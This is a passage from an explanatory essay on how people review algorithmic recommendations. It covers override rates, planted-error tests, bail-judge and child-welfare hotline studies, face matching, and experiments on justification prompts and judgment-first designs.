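| Dose or drug choice in kidney disease | 78.0% | 12% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60.2% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost exactly the same rate. Most of the kidney overrides were unsound, but most of the allergy overrides were sound, perhaps because many patients had already taken the drug without trouble. A hospital that saw only the override rates would have no reason to treat the two kinds of alert differently.

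An override is "appropriate" here if the decision was defensible on the evidence in the patient's record, whatever the outcome. Inappropriate overrides do seem to be more dangerous. In an intensive care study, Wong and colleagues found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones.

Override rates also vary by setting. In another study in the review, doctors overrode 94% of drug-interaction alerts in the emergency department and 57% on general wards. Emergency doctors may have had less time to read the alerts, or better reasons to accept a risk, and the rates fit both explanations.

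Poly and colleagues warn that frequent irrelevant alerts desensitise doctors, who then dismiss the useful ones as well. Such dismissals can involve as little thought as rubber-stamping. A doctor in a hurry can dismiss an alert without reading it, just as a Polish counsellor in a hurry could accept the profile unread. When people don't read what the system gives them, the override rate can therefore be near zero or near 100%, depending on which response takes less effort.

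### Telling agreement from deference

If reviewers record a decision before they see the recommendation, researchers can calculate how often they abandon their first answer for the system's, which Ibrahim and colleagues call the "switch fraction". Suppose the benefits reviewers initially disagreed with 100 of the 1,000 recommendations and overrode 38 of those. They agreed independently in 900 cases and switched in 62. If they had initially disagreed with only 40 and overridden 38, the override rate would still be 3.8%, but they would have switched only twice.

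Portela and colleagues used this method with a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. Participants estimated the chance that a released prisoner would commit another violent crime, then saw the algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. Specialists in criminology and prison work, some of whom used RisCanvi in their jobs, revised 37% of their predictions, while data scientists revised 13%. Both groups judged the same 11 cases, including some that the algorithm got wrong, so easier cases cannot explain the difference. But the groups were small, and their answers had no effect on anyone's freedom.

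The first answer does not always show what someone would think alone. In the same experiments, some participants who knew they would see the algorithm's estimate made less accurate first predictions than people who would not see it. Portela and colleagues suggest that they may have put in less effort because they expected help. Participants' first answers also moved closer to the algorithm's as they worked through the cases. An office that used this method for months might record increasing agreement as independent when reviewers had learned what the system usually recommends. A reviewer who changes their answer is also not necessarily deferring to the system, since a recommendation can prompt them to notice a payslip they had missed.

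A planted-error test comes closer than an override rate to measuring what the public needs from a reviewer. The office inserts cases with known answers into the normal workload, gives some of them deliberately wrong recommendations, and counts how many of those errors the reviewers catch. It should include correct recommendations too, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The experiment with Greek teachers was similar, but it showed them only wrong marks. Ibrahim and colleagues list controlled studies with planted errors among the ways to compare how often people rely on a system with how often it is correct.

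This test would distinguish between the two offices with a 1% override rate. The careful reviewers would catch nearly all the planted errors, and those who chose files at random would catch about one in a hundred. The results depend on which errors are planted, since reviewers may spot an impossible date of birth but miss a plausible but false income figure. Reviewers may also try harder if they know about the test. Small tests are imprecise. A reviewer who catches 30 of 50 planted errors has a detection rate of 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The office must also withdraw the invented cases before anyone acts on them.

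Time per case is easier to collect. If a file takes ten minutes to read and a reviewer approves the recommendation after 40 seconds, the reviewer has not read it all. A long time is weaker evidence of careful review, because the file may have been open while the reviewer was doing something else. Records of which documents a reviewer opened help somewhat, and Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracking whether people check sources. Some cases need only a quick look, so if a manager sets a minimum time, reviewers may simply wait longer before clicking.

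An office can also compare reviewers who receive similar cases, ideally by allocating files at random. If one reviewer overrides 2% of recommended refusals and another overrides 20% over several hundred files, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. At least one of them is probably making many mistakes, though the comparison does not show which. Similar rates are less informative, because reviewers who accept every recommendation without opening the file will all have an override rate of zero.

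## When overrides improve decisions

A yes/no recommendation is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts or overrides it, so each reviewed case ends in one of four ways. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, use these four outcomes to work out when a reviewer makes an AI system's decisions more accurate. The 1,000 applications in the invented benefits office divide as follows:

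| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | 895 correct acceptances | 67 wrong acceptances |
| Reviewer overrides | 15 wrong overrides | 23 correct overrides |

The system alone is right in 910 cases. The final decision is right when the reviewer accepts a right recommendation or overrides a wrong one, which happens in 895 + 23 = 918 cases. Each correct override adds one right decision to the system's total, and each wrong override removes one. With every quantity as a share of all cases:

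final accuracy = system accuracy + correct overrides − wrong overrides

If p is the share of overrides that are correct, then correct overrides equal the override rate times p, and wrong overrides equal the override rate times 1 − p. So:

final accuracy = system accuracy + override rate × (2p − 1)

Overrides improve accuracy if more than half of them are correct and reduce it if fewer are. In the benefits office, 23 of the 38 overrides are correct (p ≈ 61%), so accuracy rises from 91% to 91.8%.

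It is hard for half of all overrides to be correct, because most of a good system's recommendations are right. If the reviewers reversed 38 recommendations at random, only about 9% of those would be wrong ones, and accuracy would fall to about 87.9%. The system makes about ten right recommendations for every wrong one, so reviewers have to override wrong recommendations at about ten times the rate of right ones just to keep accuracy the same. The benefits reviewers do better than this, overriding 25.6% of wrong recommendations and 1.6% of right ones. But if a better system were wrong in only 5% of cases, and the reviewers kept the same two rates, their overrides would lower accuracy from 95% to 94.7%.

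Schoeffer and colleagues show that reviewers always reduce accuracy if their override rate is more than twice the system's error rate. In the benefits office, that limit is 18%. Above it, even reviewers who corrected all 90 errors would also overturn more than 90 correct recommendations.

Eight overrides, all correct, would also have produced 91.8% accuracy. An office that measured only final accuracy could not tell whether its reviewers made a few overrides and got them right, or made many and were right barely more than half the time.

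The formula works only when there are two options. Polish job centres sorted people into three profiles, so a counsellor could override a wrong profile and choose another wrong one.

### When one error is worse than the other

The formula also treats a wrong refusal and a wrong payment as equally bad. The benefits reviewers cut wrong refusals from 50 to 35, but they raised wrong payments from 40 to 47. If R is the cost of a wrong refusal and P the cost of a wrong payment, then:

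net benefit of overrides = 15R − 7P

If the office considers a wrong payment three times as bad as a wrong refusal, the result is 15 − 21 = −6. Review has then made the overall outcome worse, even though more decisions are correct.

The break-even point now depends on which recommendation the reviewer reverses. Overriding a recommended refusal avoids R if the reviewer is right and adds P if the reviewer is wrong, so it is worthwhile on average if p × R is greater than (1 − p) × P. That means:

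p > P / (P + R)

How often reviewers must be right for their overrides to improve decisions depends on which error is worse. If a wrong refusal is three times as bad as a wrong payment, they must be right in more than 25% of the refusals they reverse, but in more than 75% of the payments they reverse. They were right in 18 of the 30 refusals they reversed (60%) and 5 of the 8 payments (62.5%), so this office would do better to let them reverse recommended refusals but not recommended payments.

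### Missing outcomes

An office can do these calculations only if it knows whether each override was correct. A court can check the overrides that release defendants but not the ones that detain them, because nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released.

Comparing judges and algorithms only on released defendants can mislead, because judges choose whom to release. They may detain some low-scoring defendants because of signs of danger that the algorithm's inputs leave out. The low-scoring defendants they release would then be safer than low-scoring defendants in general, and the algorithm would look better than it is.

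Assumptions about how detained defendants would have behaved if released are not much use either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tried this with 62 bail judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on whether the assumption was that every detained defendant would have broken the rules or that none would.

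### Bail judges in a mid-Atlantic city

Angelova and colleagues found a better method and applied it to 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic American city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm there gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for new arrest, about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release, 54% of recommendations to detain, and 18% of recommendations overall. They still responded to the algorithm, since release rates fell sharply at the score where its recommendation changed from release to detention.

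A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct (missed hearings or new arrests), even if that judge is good at predicting it. Angelova and colleagues separated skill from leniency by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who releases 85% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who agreed with the algorithm about who was risky and differed only in how many people to release would do exactly as well as the algorithm in this comparison.

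Some of that 85% were in jail, so their outcomes are still missing. The court's rota makes it possible to estimate them. It assigned judges almost at random among defendants arrested at about the same time, so each judge received a similar mix of people. If one judge released everybody below a certain score, the misconduct rate among those people would be a fair estimate for all defendants below that score, including the ones other judges detained.

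Where no judge released every defendant, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They fitted a straight line and extended it to a release rate of 100%, where it reached a misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants. They repeated this at a series of score cutoffs to get the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at every judge's release rate.

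The study estimates that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, which is about 300 more offences a year. It also estimates that 69% of judges did worse than someone releasing the same number of defendants at random.

The estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm is much firmer than the estimate that 69% did worse than chance. The margins of error are about 12 and 28 percentage points respectively, so the share who did worse than chance could be less than half. The main result does not depend heavily on the straight line. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each score, and assumed the most favourable outcomes for the judges beyond that point, at least 87% still did worse than the algorithm.

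Judges might also have been pursuing goals other than low misconduct. The law in this city requires them to consider only misconduct, but it does not specify how much worse a violent crime is than a missed hearing. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Racial fairness does not explain the result either, because the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have smaller gaps between the release rates of white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk.

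### What the better judges did differently

The estimates for individual judges are noisy, so Angelova and colleagues split the judges into two groups. The "low-skill" group contains judges with at least a 90% estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm, and the "high-skill" group contains everyone else, so some of its members may also be worse than the algorithm. As a group, though, the high-skill judges had a misconduct rate 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm would have had, while the low-skill judges' rate was 3.5 points higher. Judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half, so luck alone does not explain these differences.

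Judges in the high-skill group overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records, so a court could not have identified them from their override rates. The two groups also had similar experience and political affiliations. Police work was the only background that predicted skill, with former officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

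The groups differed in how they used facts that the algorithm did not have. Judges generally decided before the hearing, based on a report that described the charges and sometimes included a note from court staff that the defendant might be a threat to others. Low-skill judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They gave too little weight to the staff's warnings, which did predict misconduct.

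Low-skill judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant before them. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The rate for high-skill judges hardly changed. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the low-skill group put more weight on race, while the high-skill group put more on mental health, drug use and ability to pay.

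High-skill judges may owe part of their advantage to the conditions they set for release, as well as to better prediction. They were more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment, contact bans and supervision, while low-skill judges relied more on cash bail. Treatment and supervision may have prevented some misconduct among the people high-skill judges released.

The Dane County bail trial seems to contradict the study by Angelova and colleagues, because the formula used in Dane County would have done worse than the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that a large language model would have done worse too. But the trial had only one judge, who could have been one of the better ones. Part of the formula's poor result also came from being harsher, since following it would have meant more cash bail than the judge set. Angelova and colleagues avoided this kind of difference by having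 the algorithm release the same share of defendants as each judge.

### Wrong scores on a child-maltreatment hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers another way to study overrides. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, using records of the family's contact with welfare services, courts and health services. If the score for the risk that a child would end up in care was 18 or more, the tool flagged the report for investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to override the flag.

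The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had displayed the wrong score for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Most of the errors were small, but some changed whether the tool flagged a report.

Workers investigated 66% of all flagged reports, but only 57% of those the tool had flagged by mistake. They were even better at noticing risk the tool had missed. Among reports with displayed scores from 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. When the tool failed to flag a report it should have flagged, workers were about as likely to investigate as when the flag appeared, even if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

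De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that this was possible because workers had heard the call and could still open the underlying records, which were correct. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed. Newer staff who had always worked with a score might not have done as well.

None of this requires a worker to have noticed that a score was wrong. Before the county introduced the tool, workers investigated 58% of the reports that it would have flagged, because they were looking at many of the same facts. Their decisions would therefore follow the correct score to some extent even if they ignored the displayed one. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) found, from transcripts of their discussions, that caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. If Allegheny's workers did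 the same, an error in a middling score would have made little difference to them. But they did not ignore the tool altogether, since after its launch they investigated 71% of the reports that deserved a flag, up from 58%.

The flag also influenced the workers somewhat when it was wrong, since they still investigated 57% of the mistakenly flagged reports. A follow-up with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), describes a slight tendency towards automation bias in cases that needed a supervisor's approval. The workers' decisions also produced much smaller racial and economic disparities than the algorithm alone would have.

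### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

The two studies apply different tests, so they don't give opposite answers on whether people should override algorithms. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether workers were more likely to override a wrong score than a right one, while Angelova and colleagues asked whether judges' decisions, taken together, led to less misconduct than the algorithm's would have. Reviewers can pass the first test and fail the second, as the benefits reviewers would if their system were wrong in only 5% of cases.

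The hotline workers overrode 34% of all flags and 43% of the mistaken ones. At those rates, most overrides would have been of mistaken flags only if more than about 40% of all flags were mistaken. That seems unlikely, because the displayed scores were usually the same as the correct ones or close to them. Most overrides therefore probably went against flags that the tool had calculated correctly. They would count as harmful under the accuracy formula if the recalculated score is taken as the right answer.

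However, the recalculated score is only what the tool would have displayed without the fault, not the right answer. A family with a high score may not need a visit, perhaps because an investigator went there last month. Hotline workers had several aims, and the score covered only one. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, by contrast, had a single legal aim that researchers could measure, so an override that increased misconduct was a mistake by the legal standard.

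De-Arteaga and colleagues have some evidence that comes closer to measuring an outcome. Among investigated reports with displayed scores from 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests the workers were right to be concerned. But the same agency decided whether to open a case, and nobody knows what investigators would have found in the homes they did not visit.

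Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, solved that problem by using hospital records, which cover children whether or not an agency investigates their families. In their randomised trial of 4,681 reports, teams of about five child-protection workers could consult a similar risk score for some families but not for others. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had the score, although teams investigated the same share of families with and without it.

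The teams achieved this by choosing better which families to investigate, especially in complicated cases, and not by following the score. They investigated no more high-scoring children than before. Their notes suggest that the tool saved them from searching for a family's history, so they could focus more on recent changes. A high score indicated that a child was at high risk, but the workers also had to judge whether a visit would help.

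Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They had to model this comparison because letting the algorithm decide was neither legal nor practical. The reduction in injuries is stronger evidence because it comes directly from the randomised trial, but it shows the benefit of giving people the score, not of letting them override it.

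The information available to reviewers probably explains some of the remaining difference. Hotline workers could listen to a caller and check the original records, so they had a good chance of noticing when the score did not fit the case. The bail judges usually decided from a printed report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and typically asked the defendant no questions. The judges had facts that the algorithm lacked, but most used them badly.

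Whether an override helps also depends on the kind of error. A reviewer with correct records can see that a database has returned a zero for a parent with a long history of convictions. Those records help less when the inputs are right but the prediction is poor, which is how a working algorithm usually errs. The Allegheny study is therefore good evidence for letting people override a system that may malfunction, but the bail study is a good reason not to assume that they also improve decisions when the system is working normally.

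Even in the bail study, requiring every judge to follow the algorithm would have prevented the best judges from improving on it. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching the other judges which facts to consider, or adding those facts to the algorithm. If a court instead retrained its algorithm on every override, most of the training data would come from judges who did worse than the algorithm.

### Face matching and the choice of reviewer

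Reviewers also differ in accuracy on tasks that have a definite answer, such as deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Border agencies and police forces often have software propose a match and a person confirm it. On standard tests with unfamiliar faces, some people score almost perfectly, while others do barely better than chance. In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) found that people matched faces better when they could see the decisions of a simulated recognition system, but did worse than the system alone. Participants reversed some of the system's correct answers and left some of its errors uncorrected.

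Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of face recognition ability and race*, studied this variation on a larger scale. They gave a standard test of face recognition to nearly 4,000 people and compared people's judgements of how similar faces looked with those of six recognition systems. People who scored well on the test saw similarity much as the software did. They matched its judgements at least 15% more often than weaker recognisers, according to the Lucy Family Institute's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*

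A reviewer who often disagrees with the software may therefore be bad at recognising faces rather than unusually vigilant. Dobolyi told CU Boulder Today, in *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), that an agency needs to measure how good its reviewers are, just as it would test a model. The study measured agreement about similarity, not whether people caught the software's mistakes, so it does not show how good they are at overriding it. A strong recogniser who made all the same mistakes as the software would constantly agree with it and correct none of them.

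Skilled reviewers also need restraint. A reviewer who overrides the software at every disagreement ends up only as accurate as they would be alone. If the software were right 97% of the time, the passport officer with 95% accuracy would lower the result to 95% by doing this, and the officer with 57% accuracy would lower it to 57%. To improve on the software, an officer has to accept its answer in most disagreements and override it only when it is more likely than not to be wrong. An agency can test whether officers do this by giving them pairs of photographs with known answers, first without the software's answer and then with it on the screen.

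## Whether asking reviewers for reasons changes their decisions

An agency that cannot choose its reviewers by skill can still change how they work, for instance with a justification prompt, which requires them to record why they accepted or overrode a recommendation. The idea is that people decide more carefully when they know they will have to explain their decisions.

Justification prompts, which ask reviewers to write down their reasons, are easy to confuse with two other measures. System explanations show the basis for the software's recommendation, for example by displaying "income above the limit in March" beside a recommendation to refuse benefits. Judgment-first designs make reviewers commit to a decision before they see the recommendation. Neither measure requires reviewers to write reasons. Most of the experiments relevant to justification prompts tested one of these other measures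 or accountability in general, so much of the evidence is indirect.

### The cost of disagreeing

Polish job centres demanded a typed justification only from counsellors who changed a profile. An office could instead demand reasons only for acceptances, or for every decision. It must also choose when to ask. A prompt that appears after the reviewer has submitted a decision can affect that decision only if the reviewer expected the prompt. One that appears before the final click gives even a reviewer who did not expect it a chance to reconsider. The form of the justification can range from a menu of stock reasons to a paragraph that cites documents in the file. A menu takes seconds, but a reviewer can pick an option without thinking about the case.

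What triggers the prompt is probably the most important choice, because it can make disagreeing with the system more work than agreeing. Let q be the reviewer's own estimate of the chance that a recommendation is wrong, and V the value the reviewer places on getting the decision right. Let d be the effort of justifying a disagreement and a the effort of justifying an agreement. If the decision is yes/no and both errors are equally bad, overriding is worth qV − d to the reviewer and accepting is worth (1 − q)V − a. The reviewer therefore overrides if:

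q > 1/2 + (d − a) / (2V)

Without any prompt, the reviewer overrides whenever the recommendation seems more likely wrong than right. Suppose that writing a reason takes three minutes and costs the reviewer a fifth of V. In the invented benefits office, with its 38 overrides and 962 acceptances, the options compare as follows, if the number of overrides stays the same:

| Reasons required for | Reasons written | Staff time | Reviewer overrides if q is above |
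|---|---|---|---|
| No decisions | 0 | 0 hours | 50% |
| Overrides only | 38 | 1.9 hours | 60% |
| Acceptances only | 962 | 48.1 hours | 40% |
| All decisions | 1,000 | 50 hours | 50% |
| A random 5% of decisions | 50 | 2.5 hours | 50% |

Asking for reasons only for overrides takes two hours of staff time instead of fifty, but it leads reviewers to accept some recommendations they believe are probably wrong. The effect is larger for a reviewer in a hurry. If avoiding three minutes of writing is worth two fifths of V to that person, the threshold for overriding rises to 70%. Asking for reasons for a random sample of decisions takes about as little staff time, and it doesn't favour agreement as long as reviewers cannot tell in advance which decisions the office will pick.

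The drop in engagement in *Bias in the loop* gives this reasoning some support. In that study, too, only people who disagreed with the AI had to do extra work, although they had to make a correction rather than write a reason.

Making overrides harder can improve accuracy. If a prompt discouraged 13 of the benefits reviewers' 15 wrong overrides and only 5 of their 23 correct ones, accuracy would rise from 91.8% to 92.6%, even though the number of overrides would fall by almost half. If it discouraged half of each kind, accuracy would fall to 91.4%. An agency whose staff are overconfident, as many of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city seem to have been, might benefit from making overrides somewhat harder. But this would discourage busy reviewers as well as unsure ones, and the busy ones may be right.

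### The argument for prompts

Supporters of justification prompts expect more from them than friction. Their argument is roughly this:

1. A reviewer who expects to give reasons thinks harder about the case.
2. A reviewer who thinks harder notices more of the system's errors.
3. A reviewer who notices an error overrides the recommendation.
4. Therefore, asking for reasons leads reviewers to correct more errors.

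Each premise could be false while the others are true, and researchers have tested them in different settings.

### Accountability and effort

In psychology, accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs or actions to others. Two laboratory studies suggest that it can reduce over-reliance on automation. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), participants held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable.

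Imposing accountability had no significant effect on professional pilots when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had them fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors. However, nobody had assigned them to feel that way, and a conscientious pilot would probably both feel accountable and check the instruments. Perhaps the pilots differed from the students because pilots already expect to answer for their flying, so a further instruction adds little. If so, a prompt may also do little for a caseworker who already takes the job seriously.

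Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA on several experiments with students, describes a related pattern. In one experiment, students flew a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that told them when to press certain buttons. Those who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors. This is again a correlation, based on 39 people who filled in a questionnaire afterwards.

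The effect of accountability also depends on who will read the reasons. Tetlock (1985), in *Accountability*, argues that people who can predict what their audience wants to hear tailor their account to it at the expense of accuracy. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, make a similar point about managers. Accountability often makes people work harder and decide better, but anticipating a third party's preferences can make their decisions worse. A Polish counsellor who knew that the ministry could inspect every changed profile could easily guess which decision it would prefer. Asking for reasons in that setting could make a reviewer think hard about how to avoid trouble, and the easiest way would be to accept the recommendation.

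So the first premise is plausible, but it depends on who reads the reasons. Reviewers are more likely to think carefully about a case when they write for a colleague with no known preference for the software than when they write for the official who bought it.

### Whether more thought finds more errors

Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) ran the most direct test of written justification, though it did not involve AI. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, they asked 144 people to estimate how poisonous cartoon bugs were on a scale from 0 to 50. A formula determined each bug's toxicity from four visible features, such as leg length and number of spots, and participants had to learn it from experience. Each person made 250 estimates and was given the right answer after each one.

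One group also had to justify 20 of these estimates in writing, clearly enough for a stranger to reach the same number. The better the stranger did, the better the writer's chance of winning a €50 voucher. The computer chose the 20 at random, and participants learned that they had to justify an estimate only after giving it. A second group instead broke down 20 of their estimates into the contribution of each feature, and a third group did neither.

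All three groups learned equally well. The results were about five times more likely if justification had no effect on error than if it had one (a Bayes factor of about five). This is moderate evidence of no effect, which is more informative than merely failing to find one.

Bugs may have been a poor choice of subject. The formula multiplied some features together, and people usually handle such problems by remembering similar cases instead of applying a rule. Earlier research had found that accountability helped only when people could reach the answer by weighing each fact and adding up the results. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with a task of that kind, but justification did not improve accuracy in that one either.

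Having to explain their estimates did make people less confident in them. This had no consequence in the bug task because there was no one else to defer to. But if writing reasons makes reviewers less sure of themselves, some may become more willing to accept a system's recommendation, which is the opposite of what the prompt is for. Nobody seems to have tested this, and reviewers who had to justify accepting a recommendation might instead become less sure of it.

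Hoffmann and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who had to justify their decision process used more of the available information, but also paid more attention to irrelevant information. Many of the bail judges relied on irrelevant information when they detained people for having no telephone number. Having to write "no telephone number" on a form might have made that reason seem more respectable to them.

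Skitka tested the effect of directly ordering people to check an automated aid. The experiment used the same flight simulation, with 48 students working alone and 96 working in pairs. The aid gave six wrong instructions, such as telling the crew to respond to a gauge that was normal. Everyone knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right, so they only had to look at another part of the screen to catch an error. Crews still followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions.

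Half the crews saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid. It made no significant difference. Neither did a second crew member. The training that students received beforehand did matter:

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Told they could check the aid | 3.84 |
| Told they must check the aid | 3.31 |
| Told about typical errors with automation, and that they must check | 2.59 |

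The third group did significantly better than the other two. The instruction to check, without the lesson on typical errors, did not clearly improve performance. Even the best training had no effect on errors of omission, when the aid did not report an event.

A justification prompt is meant to make people look at the evidence, but these students mostly did not look even when the researchers told them to verify. An instruction to verify does not ask for reasons, though, and it is easier to ignore than an empty text box. Knowing how the aid was likely to mislead them did help the students. For a benefits office, a prompt that names a known weakness of its software, such as "Does the income figure match the payslip?", might therefore work better than one that asks "Why do you agree?"

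### Judging the case first

Judgment-first designs are a good way to examine the third premise. If the reviewer's first answer was right and the system was wrong, the reviewer only has to keep that answer to correct the error.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known early experiment on such designs. The 199 participants, recruited online, saw pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a replacement that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested answers and explained them. On a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing a harmless one.

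Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to force them to think, which the researchers called cognitive forcing functions. The first made people answer and then let them revise. The second made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third hid it until they clicked a button. Another group had no AI.

| Share who chose the right ingredient to replace | AI wrong | All questions |
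|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| AI suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| One of the forcing designs | 27% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs were right more than three times as often as people who saw its suggestion immediately, but still far less often than people who had no AI.

Across all questions, the forcing designs made no significant difference. A gain of 19 percentage points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong should have added nearly 5 points to the total, but the total rose by only 1. People using the forcing designs therefore probably did about 5 points worse when the AI was right, although the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. If so, the extra wrong overrides roughly cancelled out the extra correct ones.

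The experiment is weaker evidence for judging first than its reputation suggests. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so making people wait may work as well as making them answer first. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly improved the complete answer (both the ingredient and its replacement) only among participants who said they enjoyed mental effort. People also gave lower ratings to the designs that did most to stop them following bad advice, which is a problem for an office that needs its staff to use the system willingly.

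A more recent trial with medical staff was less encouraging. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 30 practising physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. They then lowered its accuracy during the session, from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%.

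Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half classified the recording first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Schlicker and colleagues predicted that the second group would catch more errors. Overall, the two groups performed about equally well. In the last block, those who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

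Every recommendation in that block was wrong, so these percentages are also override rates. The group that judged first was right more often before seeing the AI's answer than after, so some of them must have given up a correct diagnosis.

This is a serious problem for the third premise. A reviewer who disagrees with a system cannot tell from the disagreement alone which of them is wrong. The participants sided with the AI too often. Their confidence in their own first answers fell during the session, even though those answers did not become significantly less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said they had noticed the decline when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

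There are reasons for some caution about the lower score in the last block. Each group had only 24 people, and in that block the researchers had deliberately paired each sound with a picture from a different recording. The participants could not examine the patient or look anything up. It is also unusual for a system to fail this completely. In the first block, when the AI was right 90% of the time, participants brought the accuracy down to 81%. The trial is good evidence that judging first does not guarantee better oversight, but weaker evidence that it makes oversight worse.

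Other studies support having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's recommendation, as the legal experiments described earlier did when the AI was wrong. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, reports that both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view. Physicians deferred especially strongly when they saw an AI-written explanation first.

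The tasks may account for some of the disagreement. Someone who has noticed rice on a plate can look again and see that the AI missed it, while a faint heart murmur may be no clearer the second time. Judging first should help most when the reviewer can settle the question by going back to the evidence. An office that has reviewers judge first could also ask for reasons only when they abandon their own answer, though none of these experiments tried that. The extra work would then fall on switching to the system's view instead of on resisting it.

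### Explanations written by the system

In practice, system explanations can change how often reviewers override the software without making the overrides better. This can happen even though seeing the software's reasons gives reviewers something definite to check, which might seem to make justification easier.

Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* summarises an experiment by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl. An AI system read short biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants saw the words that had supposedly influenced each prediction and decided whether to override it. Some explanations highlighted relevant words, such as "research" or "schools", while others highlighted gendered words, such as "he" or "she".

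People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanations showed them the gender words, because they suspected it of bias. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others, and the explanations did not make decisions better or fairer. A manager tracking only the override rate would have concluded that the explanations made people more vigilant. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an evaluation of parole decisions, reaches a more favourable conclusion, so the result may depend on what the explanation covers.

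Explanations can also push people toward accepting an AI's recommendation, particularly when a language model writes them. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, using a real competition for health projects run by the entrepreneurship programme MIT Solve. They had 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screen 48 entries for the next round. Some evaluators worked without AI, while others saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, either alone or with a written rationale.

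Evaluators with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. Adding a rationale to the recommendation had no significant further effect when the criterion was factual, but when it was a matter of opinion, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. Experts were as susceptible as other evaluators.

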